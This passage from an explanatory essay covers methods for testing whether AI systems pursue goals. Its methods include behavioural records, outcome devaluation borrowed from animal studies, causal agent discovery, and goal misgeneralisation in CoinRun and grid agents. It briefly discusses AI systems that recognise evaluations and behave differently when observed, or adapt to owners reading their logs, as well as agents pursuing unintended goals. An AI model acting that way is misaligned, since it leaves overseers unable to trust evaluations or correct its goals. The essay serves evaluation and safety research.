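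The drop from 37.8 to 2.4 is surprisingly steep for a policy that usually acts correctly. A likely cause is that MEG's model assigns lower probability to mistakes with worse consequences, while random errors take the agent over the cliff as readily as anywhere else. The model can only fit such errors with a lower β, and then it predicts the good moves badly too. If so, a system whose mistakes are equally likely whatever their consequences may look much less goal-directed than it is.

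When the researchers enlarged the goal region, the best policy's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three, and was 18.9 with four. The score for the best-fitting utility stayed between 32 and 36. With one goal square, the utility the network found scored 34.3, lower than the true reward, so the search had presumably stopped early.

A low score may also mean that the task was hard. Arghal and colleagues scored their language-model agent by how many of its moves were optimal and by how far its mix of moves differed from that of the best policy. The agent did worse on both measures when the grids were larger or had more obstacles, even though its instructions were the same. A tester can fairly compare a system's scores only across tasks of similar difficulty, unless the tester first finds out what the system is capable of.

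### Missing cheese, black holes and second mice

Rajcic and Søgaard describe several cases in which they think the definition behind MEG fails. In one, the grid contains no cheese. Every path is then equally good, so a wandering mouse looks the same as one searching for cheese. They conclude that, without some qualification, the definition would count every system as goal-directed towards everything it cannot influence.

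MEG's third property covers this case, because a mouse that cannot affect whether it gets cheese scores 0 however it moves. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in such a grid, so all behaviours tie and the mouse might still want cheese. They are right that the behaviours tie, but this only means that the grid provides no evidence about what the mouse wants. MacDermott and colleagues warn against treating a lack of evidence as a lack of goal-directedness. A stone that craves cheese but cannot move also scores 0, for the same reason as the mouse.

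It is less clear whether the third property applies to the black hole, which the mouse falls into whichever way it goes. The property requires that no causal path lead from the mouse's move to the outcome, and Rajcic and Søgaard point out that one could draw the model with such a path. The score is 0 in either case, because the proof of the property relies on every policy having the same expected utility. That is also true here, and it leaves the most random policy as the only model of goal pursuit. If the tester cared how soon the mouse fell in, the mouse's moves would matter and the score could be above 0.

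None of the propositions covers the case with two mice. Each mouse can smell the cheese and see the other's decision, and they move at the same time, so each decision depends on the other. This creates a loop in the causal model, and MEG requires a model without loops. If the mice are competing and one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it must work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory has methods for solving such problems, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

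A tester can sometimes avoid the difficulty. If the second mouse follows a fixed rule and reacts only to earlier moves, it is part of the first mouse's environment, and the tester can score the first mouse as before. This doesn't work when the two adapt to each other, as an AI system and its users often do.

### Records that fit both explanations

In the T-junction example, the cheese was always in the right arm during training, and the mouse turned right 9 times in 10. If the mouse has a habit of turning right with probability 0.9, a record of n runs with k right turns has probability 0.9^k × 0.1^(n − k). The record has the same probability if the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.9, so the likelihood ratio, which is one probability divided by the other, is 1.

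Bayes' rule multiplies the tester's initial odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 1 here. A tester who began by thinking a habit four times as likely as cheese-seeking would therefore still think so after a million runs. MEG can't distinguish the two explanations either, because it compares cheese-seeking with chance, not with the habit. On these records, its score for getting cheese is 0.37 whichever explanation is true.

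If the cheese had been in the left arm half the time, the habitual mouse would have scored 0, while the cheese-seeking mouse would still have scored 0.37. So it is worth searching logs for times when the surroundings happened to vary, but the tester also needs to check what else varied at the same time. If the cheese was on the left only when the lights were off, the mouse may have been reacting to the dark.

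The same limit applies to more complicated systems. A goal can affect a record only through the policy it produces. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes this precise by putting two goals in the same behaviour class if they lead to the same policy in every situation the system can reach. A record therefore carries no more information about the goal than about its class.

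McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, assume that an observer knows much more, namely how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. They prove that every deterministic policy is the only best policy for some combination of goal and environment, because one can always imagine an environment where any departure from the system's behaviour makes success permanently impossible. Being optimal for some goal therefore doesn't show that a system is an agent, which they present as a challenge for Bayesian tests like that of Orseau and colleagues.

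The Bayesian test avoids the problem by restricting the possible explanations. In the grid, the environment was fixed and there were only four goals. These restrictions are sensible, but much of the result comes from them. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the companion paper, also notes that an empirical test of this sort needs classes of agents and non-agents that are already well defined. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework cannot rank explanations, and they doubt that "it believes it must act exactly as it does" would often be a useful explanation.

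*Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) suggests that the problem also arises in practice. It gave language-model agents fixed profiles, each with a belief system and a motivation, and tried to recover the profiles from the agents' decisions alone. The recovery rate for belief systems levelled off at 24%. A network with 5.55 million parameters did worse than one with 1.79 million, so a lack of capacity was probably not the cause. Many actions are ambiguous. An agent that helps another may be acting out of altruism, expecting a favour in return or building a coalition.

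Logs of real use may be better evidence of a system's goals than logs of evaluations. According to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), methods for inferring goals from behaviour typically assume that the system acts optimally, stays the same over time and doesn't change its behaviour because someone is collecting data. A system that can recognise an evaluation may violate the last assumption, in which case a limited record of good behaviour under evaluation could fit several goals. But a capable system could also take into account that its owners read logs of real use.

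### When the goal is already known

Even if a tester knew that a system was a competent agent and knew what it was trying to maximise, the tester could only partly predict from its past behaviour what it would do elsewhere. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much can be predicted. They assume that an AI system chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to its world model. They also assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment, which they call grounding. An observer sees those effects but cannot see the model, and must predict what the AI will do when an intervention fixes a variable Z, such as a patient's blood pressure, at a value z.

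The preference gap between decisions d and d′ is the expected utility of d minus that of d′ in the new environment, according to the AI's world model. Many models may fit the record, so the observer looks for the smallest gap any of them gives. If that gap is above 0, the AI will prefer d to d′ whichever model it has, and the observer can rule out d′. Bellot and colleagues call the AI weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains.

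Their Theorem 1 gives the exact condition. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and c stands for what the AI observes before it decides. For decision d in the training environment, let q be the probability that Z has the value z, let r be the probability that Z has this value and the AI observes c, and let m be the average utility when both are true. Let q′, r′ and m′ be the same quantities for d′. The AI is weakly predictable in context c if and only if some pair of decisions satisfies:

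m·r / (r + 1 − q) − (m′·r′ + 1 − q′) / (r′ + 1 − q′) > 0

The first fraction is the worst that d could do in the new environment, and the second is the best that d′ could do. The record doesn't show how cases where Z had another value would turn out with Z fixed at z, so the formula counts them all as failures for d and successes for d′. If no pair of decisions meets the condition, at least two world models fit the record but lead to different choices.

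In Bellot and colleagues' example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. There are five equally common kinds of patient, which neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart. An outcome of 1 is good and 0 is bad.

| Kind of patient | Z | Outcome with treatment 0 | Outcome with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

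Treatment 1 works for three patients in five and treatment 0 for two in five, so the AI will prefer treatment 1 here. The AI's owners then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1 for all of them. The AI observes nothing else about a patient, so r equals q and both denominators become 1.

Kinds 1 and 4 already have Z = 1, and they make up 0.4 of the population. Treatment 1 works for both kinds, while treatment 0 works only for kind 4. Nobody has seen how the other 0.6 of patients respond when Z is 1. With the second drug, treatment 1 could therefore work for anything from 0.4 to all of the patients, and treatment 0 for anything from 0.2 to 0.8 of them. The smallest possible gaps are:

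- treatment 1 over treatment 0: 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4
- treatment 0 over treatment 1: 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8

Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that reproduce the table exactly. In one, with the second drug, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. An AI with the first model would keep choosing treatment 1, and an AI with the second would switch to treatment 0, although the two had behaved identically before.

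The record would be more useful if Z = 1 had been common. Suppose 90% of the original patients had Z = 1, and that among them treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. Treatment 1 would then work for at least 90% of patients on the second drug and treatment 0 for at most 55%, so the observer could rule out treatment 0. Past behaviour is a better guide to a setting when much of the record resembles that setting.

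Prediction is also harder when the observer lacks other information. If the AI knows only that something about Z will change, but not how, the smallest gap is −1 for every pair of decisions, and the observer can never rule anything out. If the AI's world model may be slightly wrong about the training environment, the two bounds in the medical example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88.

The AI might also be pursuing its own notion of health instead of the outcome that its owners measure. If the two agree at least 90% of the time when the measured outcome is good, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, both bounds are −1. A tester who doesn't yet know a system's goal may know equally little about this relationship, so Theorem 1 is optimistic for them.

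These bounds are worst cases, and a real AI may have a less contrived world model than the ones that reach them. A tester who assumes more about how the environment works can predict more, and Bellot and colleagues show that even partial knowledge of its causal structure tightens the bounds. But the tester cannot confirm those extra assumptions from the record, and anyone who relies on them to declare a system safe should state them.

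More varied experience narrows the bounds without such assumptions. Bellot and colleagues prove this for an AI grounded in several environments. If one of these is the environment with Z fixed at 1, no unseen cases remain and the observer can calculate the preference gap exactly. Getting this kind of evidence requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing one thing and holding the rest fixed.

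The tester can intervene at the T-junction by moving the cheese to the left arm. A single left turn is then nine times as probable for a cheese-seeking mouse as for a habitual one. If the mouse turns left in nine runs out of ten, the likelihood ratio is 9⁸, or about 43 million to one, in favour of cheese-seeking.

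## Changing what the system's actions lead to

Moving the cheese at the T-junction changes what each turn leads to. Psychologists have tested animals this way for more than forty years and have found several ways the test can give a wrong answer. Most of these errors could occur just as easily with an AI system.

### Outcome devaluation

Outcome devaluation makes the outcome of an action less desirable without changing what the action does. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. One group then learned to dislike the food it had pressed for, and a control group learned to dislike the other food. Experimenters usually create such an aversion by feeding a rat the food and injecting it with lithium chloride, which makes it sick. Both groups had learned to press the lever and to dislike a food,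 but the rats that disliked the lever's food pressed less.

The lever delivers no food during the test. If it did, a rat would taste food it now dislikes right after pressing, and might learn to stop for that reason alone. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to the food pressed as much as the controls when no food arrived, which showed that they were pressing out of habit. They pressed less than the controls once pressing produced food again, so a test with food would have hidden the habit.

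*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) explains the usual interpretation. If a rat presses less, it has remembered what pressing produces and no longer wants it, so its pressing was goal-directed. A rat that keeps pressing for a pellet it would refuse to eat is acting out of habit, because the lever and its surroundings trigger the response directly.

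This reasoning only works if the devaluation succeeded. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes rats that kept pressing after devaluation but visited the food tray less often. They had evidently registered that the food was bad, even though their pressing did not reflect it.

Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), each mouse took the test twice, once after 45 minutes with the flavour it had worked for and once after the same time with another flavour. Both meals made the mouse less hungry, so a difference between the tests had to come from the flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after eating the flavour they had worked for. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats had two levers that produced different foods. They pressed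 less on the lever whose food they had just eaten than on the other, which general sluggishness could not explain.

### Contingency degradation

Contingency degradation makes an action unnecessary for getting an outcome, but leaves the outcome as desirable as before. Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of getting a pellet in each second that it presses a lever, and no chance otherwise. The experimenter then adds the same 5% chance in the seconds when it doesn't press. Pressing still produces pellets as often as before, but the rat now gets just as many by doing nothing. A rat that presses to get pellets should therefore press less, while a rat that presses out of habit should not.

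Free food also makes an animal less hungry, so it could press less whatever its reason for pressing. *Controlling one's world*, a study of primates that touched a screen for juice, has a control for this. In one session, the free juice was the same kind that the animal got by touching the screen. In another, it was a different kind, so the animal still had to touch the screen to get the first kind. If the animal touches the screen less when the two juices match, thirst cannot explain the difference.

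Some animals respond to neither test. The rats in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* pressed at the same rate after both contingency degradation and devaluation, although they ate much less of the devalued food when the experimenters offered it in the same box.

### Does practice make a habit?

The evidence is now mixed for the traditional view, described in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, that devaluation affects behaviour after moderate training but not after overtraining. If this view is correct, testers can guess how rigid a system is from how long it trained.

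Bouton and his colleagues trained rats to press a lever during a 30-second tone. Devaluation still reduced their pressing after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, whereas rats that can press at any time have formed habits after about 360. The difference seems to depend on how predictable the food is. The rats formed a habit when every tone brought at least one pellet, but their pressing stayed goal-directed when only half of the tones did. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to their actions once the reward is certain. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that pressed for alcohol still responded to devaluation after at least 100 sessions.

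Results with people are even weaker. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failed attempts to induce habits by overtraining, and identifies only one earlier experimental design that had succeeded. Two later studies repeated that design, in which people press keys for snacks and then eat one of the snacks until they are full. Many participants kept pressing for that snack after only a day of training, and the researchers concluded that a day was enough to form a habit.

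Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later, so they replaced snacks with on-screen diamonds and gold bars, each worth money. They trained 107 students for either one day or three, then told them that one of the two rewards would now cost them money. Both groups pressed much less for that reward. A statistical analysis classed 31 of the 55 students with one day of training as clearly sensitive to the change, and 40 of the 52 with three days, so longer training went with more flexibility.

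Students who found the devalued reward less unpleasant also adjusted less. The rank correlation between how well the devaluation had worked and how much behaviour changed was 0.32, and it was 0.20 and 0.28 in the two snack studies. These correlations are modest, so failed devaluation probably explains only some of the apparent habits. A tester who checked only the group average would have missed these failures, because the devaluation had worked on average in every study.

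### The digger wasp

People often illustrate rigid behaviour with a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres during the inspection, she drags it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that he moved a cricket about forty times and the wasp repeated her inspection every time. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as an example of behaviour that looks intelligent until somebody interferes with it.

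In *The Sphex story* (2013), the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the story to its origins and found that the popular version leaves out results that don't fit it. Fabre had visited another colony where the wasps repeated the inspection two or three times and then dragged the cricket straight in. Later experiments, which continued until 1985, also gave mixed results, and endless repetition was not the norm.

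Even if the wasp inspected its burrow again every time an experimenter moved the cricket, that would be weak evidence of a habit. Each inspection could still be useful, because something could have entered the burrow since the last one. To find out whether the wasp inspects for a reason, the experimenter would have to change what an inspection achieves.

### A causal definition of an agent

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turn this kind of test into a definition, proposing that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit would set different ones if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues point out that the method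 of Orseau and colleagues, which uses only a record of what a system did, could mistake such a rock for an agent.

Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the other side the rest of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Three variables describe each run: the mouse's choice D, its position X and its reward U, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not.

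Each of these variables also has a mechanism variable, which specifies how it depends on the variables that influence it. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness p, the mechanism of U is the cheese's location q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Better choice |
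|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

A mouse that wants the cheese should switch sides if only one of p and q changes, and choose right if both change. A mouse acting from habit would choose right in all four rows, and one that follows the smell of cheese without allowing for the ice would choose the wrong side in the last two.

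The discovery procedure turns results like these into a graph:

1. For each pair of variables, hold all the others fixed and vary one of the pair. If the other one changes, draw an arrow to it. The mouse example has six variables, counting the mechanisms, so there are 30 possible arrows to check. For a cheese-seeking mouse, this gives D → X → U, an arrow from each mechanism to its own variable, and arrows from the mechanisms of X and U to the mechanism of D.
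2. For each arrow between mechanisms, find out whether the system cares about the variable for its own sake. Suppose the mouse gets cheese at random, wherever it stands. It then has no reason to take the ice into account, so its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. Its reward leads to nothing further, so there is nothing to cut off there.
3. For the arrows that remain, cut off the effects of the system's own choice. If the mouse lands on a random side whatever it chooses, it should stop responding to where the cheese is. An arrow that survives step 2 and disappears here is called terminal.
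4. Label the variable whose mechanism a terminal arrow starts from as a utility, and the variable whose mechanism it points to as a decision. Here U is the utility and D is the decision, while X is neither.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. One is that agents always respond optimally to a change, which few real systems do. Another is that no two agents share a utility. If a person and a robot do share one, the procedure treats them as a single agent. The labels also depend on which variables the tester includes. If the tester leaves out the cheese, the procedure will label the mouse's position as its utility, because position is then the last variable in the graph that the mouse responds to.

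The same method can reveal influence that a simpler diagram hides. Some researchers had proposed that a content recommender should maximise the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues note that developers usually build such a model from past users' clicks. If people reacted differently to the recommendations, those clicks would differ, and so would the model's predictions and the recommender's policy. The recommender would therefore adapt to how its recommendations change people, which is a sign that it influences them in a goal-directed way.

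### When the change has to come

In the mouse example, the tester makes the same change to the ice or the cheese in every run, and waits until the mouse has finished learning before recording its new decision rule. Making the change in a single run after learning is a different experiment, because the mouse has already settled on a rule and cannot adapt it to a change it has had no chance to discover.

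Most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, stop learning before they are deployed. If their actions then start to have different effects, they follow the same policy until somebody retrains them. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent but the frozen policy generally is not. Similarly, if a heater started to cool the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when it is taken together with the process that created it.

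If the system adapts only after retraining, the tester should credit the adaptation to the training process. The frozen policy could still be harmful, because it may hold good responses for a wide range of situations, and training may have shaped them towards an outcome nobody intended. But its owner should not expect it to find a new way to reach that outcome once its usual actions stop working.

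A frozen language model is harder to classify, because it can act differently after reading that the effects of its actions have changed. Its weights stay the same, but it follows a different rule for the rest of the conversation, much as the minimax program for noughts and crosses plays differently when given new rules. It seems reasonable to count this as adaptation by the deployed system. The tester should still use changes that are unlikely to have occurred in training. Otherwise, the model may just have learned one response for doors with locks and another for doors without them.

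### GPT-OSS-20B and the useless key

Arghal and colleagues made a change of this kind in their grid experiments, in which GPT-OSS-20B walked to a goal square one step at a time. In one version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the agent had to fetch a key first. In another, the researchers left the key on the grid but removed the door. In the agent's instructions, they explained how keys and doors worked and asked it to take as few steps as possible.

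| | Key and locked door | Key but no door |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% |
| Moves that were optimal | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| Runs in which the agent picked up the key | 100% | 17% |
| Non-optimal moves that went towards the key | Not applicable | 75% |

Most of the key-fetching disappeared when the key stopped being useful, so a fixed habit of collecting keys cannot explain it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the remaining 17% occurred because the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games and did not always suppress that association. The instructions may also have contributed, since even on grids without a door they stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door.

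The 75% is less striking than it looks. On an open grid, about half of all moves bring the agent closer to any given square, so some of the mistakes would have moved it towards the key by chance. Testing the agent on a matching grid without a key would show how many.

A further experiment did include such a control. Its grids had two equally short paths to the goal, one with a useless key on it, and the researchers ran the same grids without the key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, but with 100 pairs of runs, a gap of four points could easily be chance. The paths with and without the key overlapped by only 65.6% on average, which suggests the key altered the agent's route. Some of that difference may be normal variation, because the agent chooses its moves partly at random.

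Rotating the grid, or changing its layout in other ways that kept the difficulty the same, had no such effect. Across 300 pairs of grids, statistical tests on success rates and on the share of optimal moves gave p-values between 0.18 and 0.95, all above the usual threshold of 0.05. The agent was therefore not relying on the goal being in a particular corner. The result also makes it less likely that the agent left the key alone in the grid without a door merely because that grid looked unusual.

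Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small networks for reading information from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. From the activations just before the model began its written reasoning, a probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it often missed walls. After the reasoning, accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. Another probe became more accurate, predicting the agent's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. The model seems to hold a rough map of the grid and then focus on the next step.

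Of the agent's moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% would have been right on the map that the probe recovered, so in those cases the agent may have been heading for the goal but mistaken about where things were. However, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance. The real grid also predicted the agent's moves better than the map did, with averages of about 87% and 82.5%. The researchers attribute this gap to reducing the probe's output to one square each for the agent and the goal, even when that output was blurred.

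To test whether the model used this information, the researchers copied in activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying a single layer never changed the model's next move in 456 attempts, while copying every layer always did. Copying every layer at the grid's position in the prompt is close to showing the model the other grid, so it reveals little about where the model makes its choice.

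### When a system adapts only partly

Kenton and colleagues' procedure draws an arrow whenever behaviour changes at all, so it cannot distinguish an agent that ignores useless keys from one that still collects them in 17% of runs. Removing the door is also a version of their test for what a system values for its own sake, because the key then leads to nothing further. The agent still seems drawn to the key, so by that test it may value keys slightly for their own sake.

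At least two hypotheses fit these results. The agent may fetch the key out of habit in 17% of runs, however long the detour, and behave sensibly in the rest. Or it may have a weak preference for keys that shows only when fetching one adds few or no steps. If the agent had this habit and otherwise chose evenly between the two short paths, it would pick up the key in 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.5, or about 58%, of runs. The observed 67.3% is higher, as we would expect from a preference, but 100 runs are too few to be sure. A better test would put useless keys at different distances from the shortest path. The pickup rate should fall as the detour grows if the agent has a weak preference, and stay the same if it acts out of habit.

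Evaluators should therefore judge whether a system is goal-directed separately for each outcome. In these grids, GPT-OSS-20B is goal-directed about reaching the goal square and has a small additional tendency to collect keys. Whether that tendency matters depends on what takes the place of keys in deployment. An agent that sometimes collects passwords it doesn't need requires closer attention than one that sometimes opens unnecessary files, which wastes a little time.

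### A protocol

The tester starts with an action that the system performs reliably and an outcome that the action might be for. The conditions should differ only in what the action leads to, with the same instructions, tools and starting point in each. For an agent that fetches keys, they could be:

| Condition | If the agent fetches the key to reach the goal | If it fetches the key out of habit |
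|---|---|---|
| The key opens a door that blocks the way | Fetches it | Fetches it |
| There is no door | Leaves it | Fetches it |
| Picking up the key locks an open door | Avoids it | Fetches it |
| The key has a new symbol but still opens the door | Fetches it | May leave it |

The last condition matters because a system confused by any change would also leave the key alone when there is no door, so it could be mistaken for one that had adapted. The locking key is the most demanding condition, since games rarely contain such keys and the system is unlikely to have already learned a response to them.

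The tester should clear the system's memory before each run and count only what the system does before it sees any result of the change, for the same reason that food was withheld from the rats. If the system adapts only after several failures, the tester should report that separately, because it shows that the system can learn from the new consequences but not that it anticipated them.

The number of runs needed depends on how small a difference the tester wants to detect. Ten runs per condition are enough to distinguish a system that nearly always fetches a useless key from one that hardly ever does. To tell a rate of 17% from a rate of 5%, a tester needs about 100 runs per condition for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Even if the system never fetches a useless key in 100 runs, its true rate of doing so could be as high as 3%. The runs should cover many different grids,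 because the results of ten runs on one grid may reflect a quirk of that grid.

As the snack experiments showed, the tester also has to check that the system noticed the change, in each run if possible. With a language model, the tester can copy the conversation up to the moment of choice and ask the copy what the key does now. Asking in the original run could draw attention to the change and alter the result. If the copy answers incorrectly, fetching the key isn't evidence of a habit, because a goal-directed agent with the same false belief would also have fetched it. If the copy answers correctly but the system still fetches the useless key, a habit or an attraction to keys becomes much more likely.

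## Moving the system to settings where candidate goals come apart

A tester can also rearrange the objects in an environment without changing its rules. The new setting should have the same controls and kinds of objects as in training, so that what the system learned still applies. The candidate goals should also call for different actions there. The tester then records which goal, if any, the system pursues. Moving the cheese to the left arm of the T-junction is a small test of this kind.

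The system may stop acting competently and get stuck or wander about, it may competently pursue the goal its designers intended, or it may competently pursue a different one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates these outcomes with an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changes from one episode to the next. The agent gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. During training, it learned to follow a bot that visited the spheres in the right order.

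- Collapse: when the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map.
- A different goal: when they swapped the bot for one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway. It still found its way around obstacles, and it went on collecting penalties even though its own reward was part of what it observed.
- The intended goal: an agent that was after the reward would have followed the new bot until the first penalty and then tried other orders. The researchers describe this as the ideal, but their agent didn't do it.

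If a system competently pursues a goal, that is evidence that it is an agent, even if its designers intended a different goal. To keep reaching the goal when its surroundings are rearranged, the system has to adapt its actions, which a memorised routine can't do. Whether it reaches the goal its designers intended shows how well the training worked.

Results can also fall in between. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and can pick up shields for protection. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, it still collected more shields than an agent trained on long episodes, but it also collected apples.

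### CoinRun

The first experiments of this kind used CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns reward only by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on many different levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still made its way skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

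An agent that ignores coins will still touch some of them by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper about the game, reports that an agent trained this way got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could mean only that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues found their own baseline by working out how often an agent would run into a coin it couldn't see.

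It is harder to say what the agent was pursuing instead. Every training level ended in a wall, so "reach the wall" and "move right" fitted the agent's behaviour equally well. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time went through and kept moving right. Its critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and they hardly changed when the coin was visible. The critic had learned to associate reward with reaching the wall, while the part that chose actions had learned to move right.

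The CoinRun agent's tendency to move right was more flexible than the mouse's habit of turning right at the T-junction. Every CoinRun level needs its own series of jumps, and the agent found them in levels it had never seen. It adjusted its actions to keep moving right, which is a limited sort of persistence. The experiment tested the agent only in platform levels, so it could still be a narrow optimiser.

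In a related experiment, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, which required keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where picking up every key made sense. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

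Langosco and colleagues also checked their classification with Orseau and colleagues' agents-and-devices method. They made four kinds of path through a grid and calculated how surprising each would be if it came from an agent trying to reach some square, and if it came from a mechanical device.

| Path | Surprise if an agent | Surprise if a device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in the training layout | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
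| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets lost when the starting point moves | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The method rates a path to the wrong square as just as agent-like as a path to the right one. A policy that had only memorised its route would produce the same first row, and moving the starting point exposes such a policy. However, the researchers designed these paths to be clear examples and note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

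### Defining goal misgeneralisation

Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralisation has occurred if a policy earns low reward in the new setting and the agent description predicts its behaviour there better than the device description does. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally define low reward, so a tester who uses their definition should choose a threshold beforehand.

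Shah and colleagues, who coined the term, wanted a definition that did not depend on reinforcement learning. They say that behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well. Goal misgeneralisation then requires three things of the system in the new setting:

- it is capable of achieving the intended goal;
- its behaviour is not consistent with that goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

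They provisionally count a system as capable of a task if a little further training or a better prompt would get it to do the task well. If neither would, they call the problem a failure of capability instead.

Their definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally, and several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour. This makes the definition easy to apply, but it can also count a habit as a goal. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about sums such as "j + o − 6", in which the model had to ask the user for two unknown values before answering. Given "6 + 2", it still asked "What's 6?" They describe its goal as asking at least one question before it answers. The model may just as well have picked up a habit from the examples, which all began with a question. Changing the consequences, for instance by telling the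 model that each question costs the user money, could help to distinguish a goal from a habit.

Whether a system has collapsed or is pursuing a wrong goal affects how to fix it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans using a model of how the world works and a model of what is rewarding. If the policy was acting incompetently, improving its model of the world should help. But if its model of reward is wrong, the same improvement lets it pursue the wrong goal more effectively. A wrong goal can also do more damage than incompetence. An agent that did nothing, or moved at random among the coloured spheres, would usually have scored 0 or 1, but the agent that followed the misleading bot scored far below zero.

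### Levels where the goals agree and levels where they diverge

During training, the CoinRun agent saw coins only at the end of levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when training includes a few exceptions. A level is a particular arrangement of an environment, and they classify levels by comparing the true goal with a proxy goal, a substitute that usually calls for the same behaviour. A level is distinguishing if some best policy for the proxy goal falls short on the true goal, and non-distinguishing otherwise.

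For example, suppose a mouse's intended goal is to find the cheese in a maze, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. Levels with the cheese in that corner don't distinguish between the two goals, but most other levels do.

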